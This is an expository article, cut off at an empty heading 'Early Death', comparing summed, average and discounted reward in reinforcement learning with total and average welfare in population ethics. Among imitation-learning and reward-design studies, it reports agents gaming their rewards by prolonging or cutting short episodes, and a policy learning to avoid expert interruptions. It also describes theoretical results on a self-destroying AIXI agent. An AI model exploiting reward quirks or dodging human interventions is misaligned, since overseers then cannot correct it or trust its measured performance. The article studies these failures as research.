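# Average, summed and discounted reward in reinforcement learning compared with average and total welfare

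## Rewards over time and welfare over time

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to gain numerical rewards. The rewards arrive one at a time, so anyone who trains an agent needs a rule for scoring a sequence of them. The obvious rule is to add them up, but engineers also use the average reward per step and a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on what it means to maximize reward, treats all three as forms of one problem.

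Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live, involves a similar choice. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to rank these outcomes by total welfare or by welfare per person, where welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for them. The formulas in reinforcement learning and population ethics are nearly identical, and they raise nearly the same question of whether a long run of middling moments can be worth more than a short run of excellent ones.

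### States, actions and episodes

A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a door beyond C. The state is the square the robot is on. An action is a step to the left or right, and a policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. After each action the robot receives a numerical reward, which is −1 if the robot is still in the corridor and 10 if it has gone through the door. The door is a terminal state because nothing happens after the robot reaches it. An episode is one run from the starting square to the door.

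With the policy "always go right", a robot that starts on A collects −1, −1 and 10, for a summed reward of 8. Its episode average, which is the summed reward divided by the number of steps, is 8/3, or about 2.67. A policy can also be random. A robot that tosses a coin on every square might go right, back left, and then right three times, for a summed reward of 6 over five steps and an episode average of 1.2. When chance is involved, the usual aim is to maximize the expected score, which is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

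Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with reward zero. This turns every episode into an endless sequence without changing the sum of rewards. Murphy adds that the length of an episode is generally random. The length of a conversation with a chatbot, for instance, depends on what the chatbot does and how the user replies. A task has a finite horizon if its length is fixed and known in advance. When the interaction could go on forever, Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward.

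In *Reinforcement Learning*, the lecture slides for their textbook of the same name, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how. How long to take is usually part of the "how". For example, nobody told the corridor robot to finish in three steps. The rewards and the rule for aggregating them determine the length, and a different rule applied to the same rewards can favour a different length.

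### The total view and the average view

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, states the two simplest ways of ranking outcomes that differ in how many people ever live. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. On the average view, it is better the higher its welfare per person. If $n$ people live and their average welfare is $\bar{w}$, then

$$V_{\text{total}} = n\,\bar{w}, \qquad V_{\text{average}} = \bar{w}.$$

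The total view also needs a zero on the welfare scale, which philosophers generally place at the point where a life becomes worth living.

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both have a total welfare of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view. On the average view, the smaller world is better because its average is 10 rather than 5. Adding one more person at level 5 to the larger world would make it better on the total view, but adding any number of such people would not make it better on the average view, since its average would stay at 5.

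Both views have implications that many philosophers find hard to accept. On the total view, a world of excellent lives is worse than a large enough world of lives barely worth living, which is known as the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, a world with one extremely happy person is better than a world with ten billion people who are very slightly less happy.

### Setting the two side by side

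We can match a sequence of rewards with a quantity of welfare by dividing a life, or the history of a world, into short periods called time-slices. The welfare in each time-slice is called momentary welfare.

| Reinforcement learning | Welfare |
|---|---|
| time step | time-slice |
| reward at that step | momentary welfare in that slice |
| episode | a life, or a world's history, from beginning to end |
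| episode length | number of time-slices |
| terminal state, with reward zero forever | the time after the end, if one counts it as neutral |
| summed reward | total welfare over time |
| episode average | average welfare per time-slice |

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses a curve that fits the right-hand column. The curve's height is the value of humanity at each moment, and the area under it is the cumulative value over all time. Total welfare over time is that area, and average welfare per time-slice is the area divided by the width, which is the curve's mean height.

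One could also match time steps with people, so that the number of steps corresponds to the size of the population. The arithmetic would be the same. This version is closer to what philosophers usually discuss, since nearly all of the literature that Greaves surveys assigns welfare to whole lives, and some philosophers doubt that momentary welfare is a meaningful quantity. But time-slices match rewards better because they come in order and because an agent can often choose how many there will be.

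The correspondence is purely formal and does not require that reward is welfare or that receiving it makes an agent better off. A reward is a number that a designer picks to shape behaviour, and the robot can receive 10 at the door without enjoying anything.

### Equal and unequal lengths

Take an episode of $n$ steps with summed reward $S$ and episode average $A = S/n$, and a second episode, also of $n$ steps, with summed reward $S'$ and average $A'$. Then

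$$A - A' = \frac{S - S'}{n}.$$

Since $n$ is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so summing and averaging rank the episodes the same way. They also rank policies the same way in a task with a finite horizon, because every policy's expected average is its expected sum divided by the same fixed number.

It is well known outside reinforcement learning that maximizing total utility and maximizing average utility are equivalent when the population is constant. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a machine-learning paper on evaluating systems that help people find information, compares two systems over the same population, so it replaces average utility with cumulative utility without changing the ranking. In ethics, the observation goes back to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Grill (2023) recounts in *The Sum of Averages* that Sidgwick saw his fellow utilitarians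 had overlooked how present actions affect the number of people there will be. When the total and the average favor different choices, Sidgwick sided with the total.

How far apart must the lengths be before the rankings conflict? Suppose a short episode has $n$ steps and average $b$, while a longer one has $m$ steps and a lower but still positive average $a$. Averaging puts the short episode first. Summing puts the long one first exactly when $ma > nb$, which is to say when

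$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{b}{a}.$$

An episode with a lower average reward has a higher total only if it is longer by a greater factor than its average is lower. In the example of the two worlds, the average was 10 for 100 people and 5 for 200, so both factors were 2 and the totals were equal. Average and total can therefore rank episodes of unequal length differently, but they don't always. The robot's direct trip took three steps and its wandering trip took five, and the direct trip had both the higher average and the higher total.

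Comparing cases of equal size therefore can't settle the choice between the criteria. Greaves notes that many rules for ranking populations, including various compromises between total and average, give the same ranking when the number of people is constant. Similarly, if an engineer tested agents only on games of exactly 100 moves, summing and averaging rewards would rank the agents identically. The rankings could differ only if a game could end early.

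### Averaging over people and averaging over times

"Average welfare" can mean an average over people or an average over times, and the two are easy to confuse. *Timeline Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates them. The post is an informal proposal that had not been published elsewhere. A reader objected that averages need special care when they are negative, because adding bad lives then raises the average if those lives are less bad than the average.

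In the author's example of aggregation over time, someone about to die has a welfare of 2 and can either simply die or die while creating another person with a welfare of 1. The second choice gives a timeline of two moments, with a welfare of 2 and then 1. Summing across moments favours this longer timeline, by 3 to 2, while averaging favours the shorter one, by 2 to 1.5.

Several people may be alive at any one moment, and one can also sum or average their welfare. This gives four combinations, which the author names with the rule for the timeline first and the rule for the moment second. "Total average", for instance, means averaging welfare over the people alive at each moment and then summing those averages across moments. Four invented timelines show how much the combinations can differ. Within each timeline, everyone has the same welfare at every moment.

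| Timeline | Total total | Average total | Total average | Average average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 moments, 3 people at 2 | **18** | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| B: 1 moment, 4 people at 3 | 12 | **12** | 3 | 3 |
| C: 4 moments, 1 person at 3 | 12 | 3 | **12** | 3 |
| D: 1 moment, 1 person at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

Each timeline is best on exactly one of the four scores.

The author then claims that the existing debate in population ethics is really between "total total" and "total average". This description of the average view is doubtful, because the classical version takes a single average over everyone who ever lives. Suppose one person lives in the first period with welfare 10, and three others live in the second with welfare 2 each. The classical average is 16/4 = 4. "Total average" gives 10 + 2 = 12. Even "average average" gives 6, because it gives the one early person as much weight as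 the three later people combined.

Grill defends a view close to "total average", which groups people by year of birth, averages the lifetime welfare of each group, and adds up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that economists often use similar sums of per-period averages, partly for convenience, but that the method can rank one outcome above another even when the same people exist in both and all of them are worse off in the higher-ranked one. In a small version of their case, two people born in the first period have welfare 10 and 6, and one born in the second has 2. The averages are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. If the person at 6 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit, the first period has an average of 9, the second contains people at 5 and 1 with an average of 3, and the sum rises to 12. Total welfare,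 however, falls from 18 to 15, and the classical average from 6 to 5. So although the pure total and average views agree when population size is constant, a mixture of them can disagree with both, because the groups it averages over can change in size while the population as a whole does not.

A single agent with one reward per step avoids this complication. The sum and the average within each step are the same, so the only choice is how to aggregate rewards across time.

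That choice still leaves open which moments to count. The post mentions in passing that some might score non-existence as zero, much as Murphy's terminal state keeps yielding zeros. If both of the dying person's timelines are scored this way over two moments, the shorter one becomes 2, 0. Its average is 1, now below the longer one's 1.5. Because the timelines are now equally long, averaging must rank them the same way as summing. An episode average can rank them differently only because it divides by the number of steps up to the end of the episode and ignores the zeros afterwards.

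### A stream with four possible endings

An agent receives the rewards 5, 3, 1 and −1, in that order, and may stop after any step. Stopping takes it to a terminal state, and the episode ends after the fourth reward in any case. Four episodes are therefore possible:

- 5
- 5, 3
- 5, 3, 1
- 5, 3, 1, −1

The welfare counterpart is a life, or a world, whose successive periods have welfare 5, 3, 1 and −1, and which could end after any of them. Each shorter option is the start of the longer ones, so the agent chooses only the length. The criteria imply different stopping points.

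## Summed reward and the choice of zero

Suppose an agent that maximizes summed reward can stop at any point in the stream 5, 3, 1, −1. The running totals are 5, 8, 9 and 8, so it stops after the third step. The third reward is lower than the first two, but it is positive and so raises the total, while the fourth would reduce it. Where the agent stops therefore depends on which rewards are positive, and a designer can change that by moving the zero of the scale.

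### The stopping rule

Suppose the agent has collected a total reward of $S_k$ after $k$ steps. If it stops, it keeps $S_k$, and if it continues to step $m$, its total becomes $S_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Since $S_k$ appears in both totals, the agent should continue exactly when some continuation has a positive sum.

If chance or later choices affect the rewards, let $V_k$ be the largest expected sum that the agent can still collect after step $k$. Stopping adds nothing, so

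$$V_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[\,r_{k+1} + V_{k+1}\,]\bigr),$$

and the agent continues while the second term is positive. For the stream, $V_4 = 0$ because the episode ends there. Working backwards, $V_3 = \max(0, -1) = 0$, $V_2 = 1$ and $V_1 = 4$. More reward is available after the first and second steps but none after the third.

The rule depends on the sum of all remaining rewards, so a negative reward is sometimes worth accepting. In the stream 5, −1, 4, the agent accepts the −1 to get the 4, for a total of 8. Past rewards don't affect the choice, so an agent that has collected 500 and an agent that has collected −500 should choose the same action if they face the same future.

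### Adding lives above the neutral level

The total view applies this rule to people. Adding a person whose welfare is above the neutral level, the zero of the welfare scale, makes the outcome better if nobody else loses.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, consider a planner who divides a fixed amount of one resource equally and chooses how many people there will be. Suppose there are 100 units, and a person who consumes $x$ units has welfare $\sqrt{x} - 1$, so that consuming 1 unit gives a neutral life. Under the total view, the planner chooses 25 people with 4 units and welfare 1 each, for a sum of 25. If the resource doubles, the planner chooses 50 people, still at welfare 1, so the extra resource only increases the number of people. Under the average view, the planner chooses one person, who has welfare 9 with 100 units,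 and would still choose one person with any other amount.

The repugnant conclusion is an extreme case of this. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and any population of more than 100 trillion people at welfare 0.01 has a higher total.

Summed reward has the same property. Ten steps with a reward of 100 give 1,000, and 100,001 steps with a reward of 0.01 give slightly more. If nothing limits episode length, an agent that can choose between these episodes will choose the second.

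### The same conclusion within one life

Philosophers noticed the single-life version of the repugnant conclusion before Derek Parfit named it. In the 1920s J. M. E. McTaggart compared an excellent human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that has very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and thought anyone repelled by this was mistaken. Roger Crisp later turned the example into a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and the life of an oyster with mild pleasures that lives as long as one likes. Crisp expects most people to choose Haydn. If Haydn's life has a welfare of 100 a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total welfare exceeds Haydn's after 770,000 years.

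The forum post *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* varies both the number of people and the length of their lives. It compares Alice living happily for 80 years with Alice and Bob living equally happily for 79 years each. The second seems better, and three such lives of 78 years seem better still. The author worries that repeating such steps leads to preferring a crowd of people who each live for one minute to one person with a full life.

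The steps in the example don't lead all the way to one-minute lives if we add up years. With $k$ people living $81 - k$ years each, the total is $k(81-k)$, which rises from 80 to a peak of 1,640 at 40 people and then falls. To reach one-minute lives, the later steps must add more people for each year lost. The endpoint still follows from adding up moments, because 80 years contain about 42 million happy minutes, and any larger number of one-minute lives has a higher sum.

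The author previously held roughly this view, that each moment of experience has a value and the values should be added up. The post tests this view with an imagined mind that runs one minute of Alice, then one minute of Bob, then one of Charlie, and so on without repeating anybody. Summing the moments gives this mind the same score as an ordinary happy person who lives equally long. The author finds that hard to believe, but also rejects the average view, on which it could be bad to create a happy person merely because others are happier. One commenter replied that ethics need not rank such cases. The author answered that the argument uses only which option is better at each step, not how much better it is.

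Michael Huemer, who thinks that we should accept the repugnant conclusion, argues for it in steps of this kind. His argument concerns populations, but it can be restated for years:

- Life A is one year at welfare 100.
- Life B is one year at 101, followed by 99 years at 1.
- Life C is 100 years at 3.

B seems better than A, since its first year is better and the added years are all worth living. C seems better than B, since it has a higher sum and a higher average and spreads its welfare evenly. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A. The sums give the same ranking, with 100 for A, 200 for B and 300 for C.

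Anyone who prefers A has to reject one of these steps. On the average view, the first step is wrong because average welfare falls from 100 to 2, so 99 pleasant years can make an excellent life worse even though they take nothing away from it. The case for the second step is weaker for years than for people, because fairness is a reason to even out welfare between people, but having one marvellous year and many dull ones is not obviously unfair. Still, C is higher in both sum and average, so someone who rejects the second step needs another reason to value the peak. An agent that maximizes summed reward must accept both steps.

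### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer who adds 2 to every reward in the running example gets the stream 7, 5, 3, 1, with totals of 7, 12, 15 and 16, and the agent takes all four steps. Subtracting 4 from the original rewards instead gives 1, −1, −3, −5, with totals of 1, 0, −3 and −8, and the agent stops after the first step. The differences between the rewards are the same in all three versions.

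Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cn$ to the sum of an episode with $n$ steps. If every episode has the same length, every sum changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the lengths differ, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative constant favours shorter ones.

Discounted and average reward respond differently from summed reward when the zero point changes. A discounted sum multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. The long-run average is the reward per step as the number of steps grows without bound.

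| Criterion | Effect of adding $c$ to every reward | Can the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward, all episodes $n$ steps long | adds $cn$ | no |
| Summed reward, lengths differ | adds $c$ times the episode's own length | yes |
| Episode average | adds $c$ | no |
| Discounted sum, endless operation | adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ | no |
| Discounted sum, episode ends after $n$ steps | adds $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ | yes |
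| Long-run average, endless operation | adds $c$ | no |

The episode average is the only one of these criteria for which adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even when episodes end at different times. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. When operation never ends, the constant doesn't affect which policies are Blackwell optimal either, because it changes every policy's discounted sum by the same amount at each discount factor.

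A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning, generalizes this result. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved it in 1999, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the discounted sum, the potentials between the first and last states cancel, so the added rewards total $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the second is the same for every policy from a given start, so the best policies stay the best. In tasks that end, the designer has to set the potential of terminal states to zero to get the same guarantee.

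*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats adding a constant $c$ to every reward as potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. Terminal states then have this potential too, when they should have zero, and the leftover term depends on when the episode ends. The same constant can therefore be harmless in an endless task but change the best policy in a task with terminal states.

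### Why the end counts as zero

All of this assumes that the end of an episode keeps its value of zero when the other rewards change. If a designer instead added 2 to the reward at every step, both before and after the end, every version of the running example would gain the same amount over any fixed stretch of time, and the agent would stop where it did originally. But designers rarely set a terminal reward deliberately, because the usual code sets it to zero automatically.

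*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training fast self-driving vehicles, writes out the standard code for Q-learning, a method that estimates the discounted sum an agent can expect after each action. The estimate for an action is trained towards

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1 - c_t)\,\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise. After a collision, the factor $1 - c_t$ removes everything but the last reward. A vehicle that would have gone on to collect −50 and one that would have gone on to collect 50 get the same zero for the rest of the drive.

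Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same hidden zero in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. For example, an action might lead to one observation with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes and does nothing more. They prove that the agent behaves as if that probability led to a state with reward zero forever.

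Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows the true probabilities. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value other than zero, this agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If every reward is negative and such an action is available, it takes one. Both results follow because death is worth zero, which is the lowest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the highest when they lie between −1 and 0.

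Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, because an agent given them would destroy itself once it could. They concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous. They ran no experiments, and they warn that real agents may behave differently.

AIXI has to learn the probabilities from experience. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the step was safe, because the only observation that could correct it is its own death. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows therefore falls to zero, even if the real danger remains. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it.

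### A charge per step and the critical level

We can think of a negative constant as a penalty for each step rather than a change of scale. With a penalty of 2, the rewards in the running example become 3, 1, −1, −3. The cumulative totals are 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the agent stops after the second step. It now turns down the third step's original reward of 1, which is positive but smaller than the penalty.

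In population ethics, critical-level utilitarianism does the same with lives. If $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and $\alpha$ is the critical level, the value of a population of $n$ people is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - \alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - \alpha n.$$

A life with welfare between zero and $\alpha$ is good for the person who has it, but adding it makes the outcome worse. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive critical level because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. They also note that a higher level makes the best population smaller. In the example with 100 units of the resource, raising the critical level from zero to 0.25 changes the best population from 25 people at welfare 1 to 16 people at welfare 1.5. Critical-level views are also supported by a theorem that derives them from axioms. In the argument about three lives, a critical level of 3 gives A, B and C the values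 97, −100 and 0, which blocks the first step.

If the critical level is 2, a single step with a reward of −1 counts as −3, while four steps with a reward of 1 each count as −4 in total, so the agent would choose the one bad step over the four mildly good ones. Applied to people, a positive critical level implies that adding one person whose life is not worth living can be better than adding several whose lives are. Most philosophers find that at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

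Ethicists distinguish the neutral level, which concerns what is good for a person, from the critical level, which concerns whether adding a person improves the outcome. A philosopher may also choose a scale on which a neutral life is not at zero. Blackorby and colleagues mention that the economist Partha Dasgupta represents it by a negative number, and that adding up utilities then no longer gives the total view. To get the total view, one must first subtract the neutral level from each person's utility.

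Rewards have no neutral level of their own, because a reward of 0 does not mark the point at which a moment stops being good for the robot. When the agent stops depends only on how the reward for a step compares with the zero after the end. A designer who chooses the scale's zero therefore also chooses a critical level, whether or not they realize it.

Penalties of this kind are common. They include the corridor robot's −1 per step and the penalty some developers give language models for each token, or piece of text, they produce. One could also subtract the agent's own long-run average reward at each step, so that a step counts as a gain only if its reward is above that average.

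*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses a penalty to decide how long an agent should gather information. Each step subtracts 1 from the agent's total, and stopping adds $\lambda$ times the reward for the state of its knowledge at that point. The paper rewrites this as a stream of rewards in which each step's reward is the improvement in the knowledge reward minus $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 10, further steps are worth taking only while they are expected to improve the final knowledge reward by more than 0.1 each on average.

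### Survival bias in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on the choice of zero come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second program called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward was commonly computed from $D$ as either $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, or $\log D$, which is always negative. Both rise with $D$, so both favour expert-like actions, but they have opposite effects on the length of an episode.

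Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* using a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from the second state back to the first, return to the second, and then go to the goal. With the positive formula, the reward is about 0.30 for each step from the first state to the second and about 0.48 for the step to the goal. The step back gets roughly zero because the expert never takes it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

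Kostrikov and colleagues also tried a discriminator that had learned nothing and always returned 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls over, this agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a program to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright earns points in Hopper, so rewarding the agent just for keeping going was enough to produce this score. A researcher who saw only the score might have concluded that the agent had learned something from the expert.

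The positive formula failed in two simulated robot arm tasks where speed mattered, one to reach a block quickly and one to push a block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not recover the expert's behaviour. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but it is also biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the imitator from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

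Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by no longer assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. They added a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other. If the expert finishes early, being in this state becomes a sign of expert behaviour and receives a high reward. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks.

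In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of tests. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until a limit of 10 steps or move to a terminal state. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is 1, so staying is best, and in EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so leaving is best. They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps. Two of three published implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Each implementation could succeed on the test that suited its bias without learning anything from the expert.

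A method that learns rewards from comparisons between pieces of behaviour had a different fault, and its scores ranged from expert to random across seeds. The implementation compared pieces of equal length and ignored whether the episode then ended. Since every step had the same reward, all the pieces were rated equally good, and the learned reward kept whatever values it started with.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to prolong episodes survival bias and the tendency to cut them short termination bias. They derive when survival bias should appear with a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for every expert action and zero otherwise. At the last step, the agent can finish and collect $R$, or it can repeatedly make a wrong move and correct it, collecting $R$ on every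 second step forever. The loop's discounted return is $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is at least $R$ when $\gamma$ is about 0.618 or higher. Discount factors are usually close to 1 in practice, so even a perfect discriminator would reward an agent for never finishing.

They then trained agents on five small grid tasks. In the first two, Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three it can also end in failure, for example when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task, averaged over three seeds with 20 attempts each.

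| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no learning from the expert | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

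With positive rewards, agents used up the time limit and almost never finished. A constant negative reward solved the Empty task perfectly, since agents could stop the losses only by reaching the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues' fix did badly on GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. Their fix gives a single reward to being finished, so it can't easily separate finishing well from finishing badly. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the poor result may partly reflect their implementation.

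They conclude that allowing both positive and negative rewards avoids both biases. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found the opposite on simulated robots. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
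| Always negative | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Either sign | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

All three rewards did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, the two tasks whose episodes, in their standard versions, always run for a fixed number of steps. The sign of the reward should make no difference when episodes have equal length, and it made almost none. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and only the positive reward came close to the expert's performance.

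Positive rewards didn't always work. Wang also tried the reward $e^D$, which is never below 1, and the agent scored about zero on Ant. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 for even the least expert-like behaviour harmed the early stages of learning. A large constant can make it harder for the agent to learn how to survive, even though it increases the incentive to do so.

### Termination bias in recent work

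Researchers still work around these biases. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which uses a language model to invent new formulas, includes both the positive and negative formulas as standard options. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents that prolong the episode to collect positive learned rewards and so never complete a manipulation task. The remedy it describes is to find an upper bound on the reward and subtract it, so that every step has a negative reward.

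In simulated traffic, the reward has to be raised instead. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025), the discriminator usually identifies the simulated drivers as simulated, which makes their average reward negative. Earlier work added a constant of 5 to the reward to encourage them to survive. A fixed constant becomes too small as the discriminator improves, so the newer paper adjusts it during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

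Termination bias also appears without a discriminator. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) gives an example in which every state has a cost of 10 except the successful end state, which has a cost of zero. A run that passes through six states before succeeding has a total cost of 60, while a run that fails in its third state has a total cost of 30, so the learner favours failure. The paper's remedy is to pad trajectories by repeating the failed state. When both runs contain seven states, the failed run has a total cost of 70, which is higher than the successful run's 60.

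In medicine, a designer may want to spread a final reward over the whole episode so that the agent can connect it to earlier decisions. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) warns that giving such a reward at every step typically makes an agent favour longer episodes, which here would mean more time on a ventilator. The paper's reward for days off the ventilator avoids this problem because it falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. A reward for the patient's survival does not fall this way, so the paper considers it unsuitable to give at every step.

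Assigning zero value to whatever follows the end of an episode can change behaviour even if the designer adds no reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that an expert can interrupt when something goes wrong. In one experiment, training treated each interruption as a terminal state and set the added reward to zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid interruptions, because an interruption prevented it from collecting further reward, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The remedy was to treat an interruption as a cut-off in the data, so the episode still stopped, but the training update included the estimated value of what would have come next.

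*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. A robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars and receives a constant negative reward at each step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without an added safety term ended up colliding 100% of the time. The researchers therefore let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty. Termination bias would produce these collisions, since a crash stops the negative rewards, but so could other failures of learning.

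Many standard test environments avoid the problem by rewarding survival. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), the simulated robot Ant receives a bonus of 1.0 on every step for staying healthy, and the reward for another robot, Go1, can't fall below zero, so ending an episode early can never increase Go1's summed reward. An algorithm that does well on such tasks may still learn to end episodes early on a task that penalizes each step.

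Designers can also attach a reward to the act of stopping. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image model that revises its own pictures and decides when to stop. In the first version, stopping on a wrong image carried a penalty of 0.5 and stopping on a correct one earned no bonus, so stopping broke even only if the model was certain the image was right. The second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one that was already correct, which lowered the break-even confidence to 0.5. The model began to stop on images it could still have repaired. Of its 116 failures, 112 were wrong images it had declared finished, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 79.

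## Average reward within one episode

A designer who trains an agent on summed reward has to decide where zero lies. Dividing the sum by the number of steps makes that decision unnecessary, because a further step then raises the agent's score only if its reward exceeds the average so far, rather than zero. In population ethics, comparing an added life with the existing average in this way leads to the best-known objections to the average view.

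### When another step raises the average

If an agent has collected a total of $S_k$ in $k$ steps, its episode average is $A_k = S_k/k$. After one more step the average is

$$A_{k+1} = \frac{kA_k + r_{k+1}}{k+1} = A_k + \frac{r_{k+1} - A_k}{k+1}.$$

The last term is positive exactly when $r_{k+1} > A_k$, so one more step raises the average only if its reward exceeds the average so far. In the running example, no later reward does.

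| Stop after step | Reward at that step | Summed reward | Episode average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | **9** | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 8 | 2 |

The averaging agent stops after the first step and gives up the rewards of 3 and 1 that a summing agent would collect.

An agent may need to look more than one step ahead. In the stream 5, 3, 10, the averages are 5, 4 and 6, so the agent should accept the 3 to reach the 10. In general, it should continue if some continuation has an average above $A_k$, and here the 3 and the 10 average 6.5. If every reward is the same, the average equals that reward however long the episode lasts. Freire and colleagues built two tests like this, one where every reward is 1 and one where every reward is −1, and in both an averaging agent would have no reason either to stay or to leave.

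An agent also can't use the rule to decide whether to start an episode. If it takes no steps, its total reward is zero, but its average reward is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

Suppose the first step gives a reward of −10 and every later step gives −4. The average is −10 after one step, −7 after two, −6 after three, and $-4 - 6/n$ after $n$ steps. It keeps rising towards −4 without reaching it, so an agent that maximizes the average never has a reason to stop. The sum falls by 4 with every later step, so an agent that maximizes the sum would stop as soon as it could.

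### Early Death

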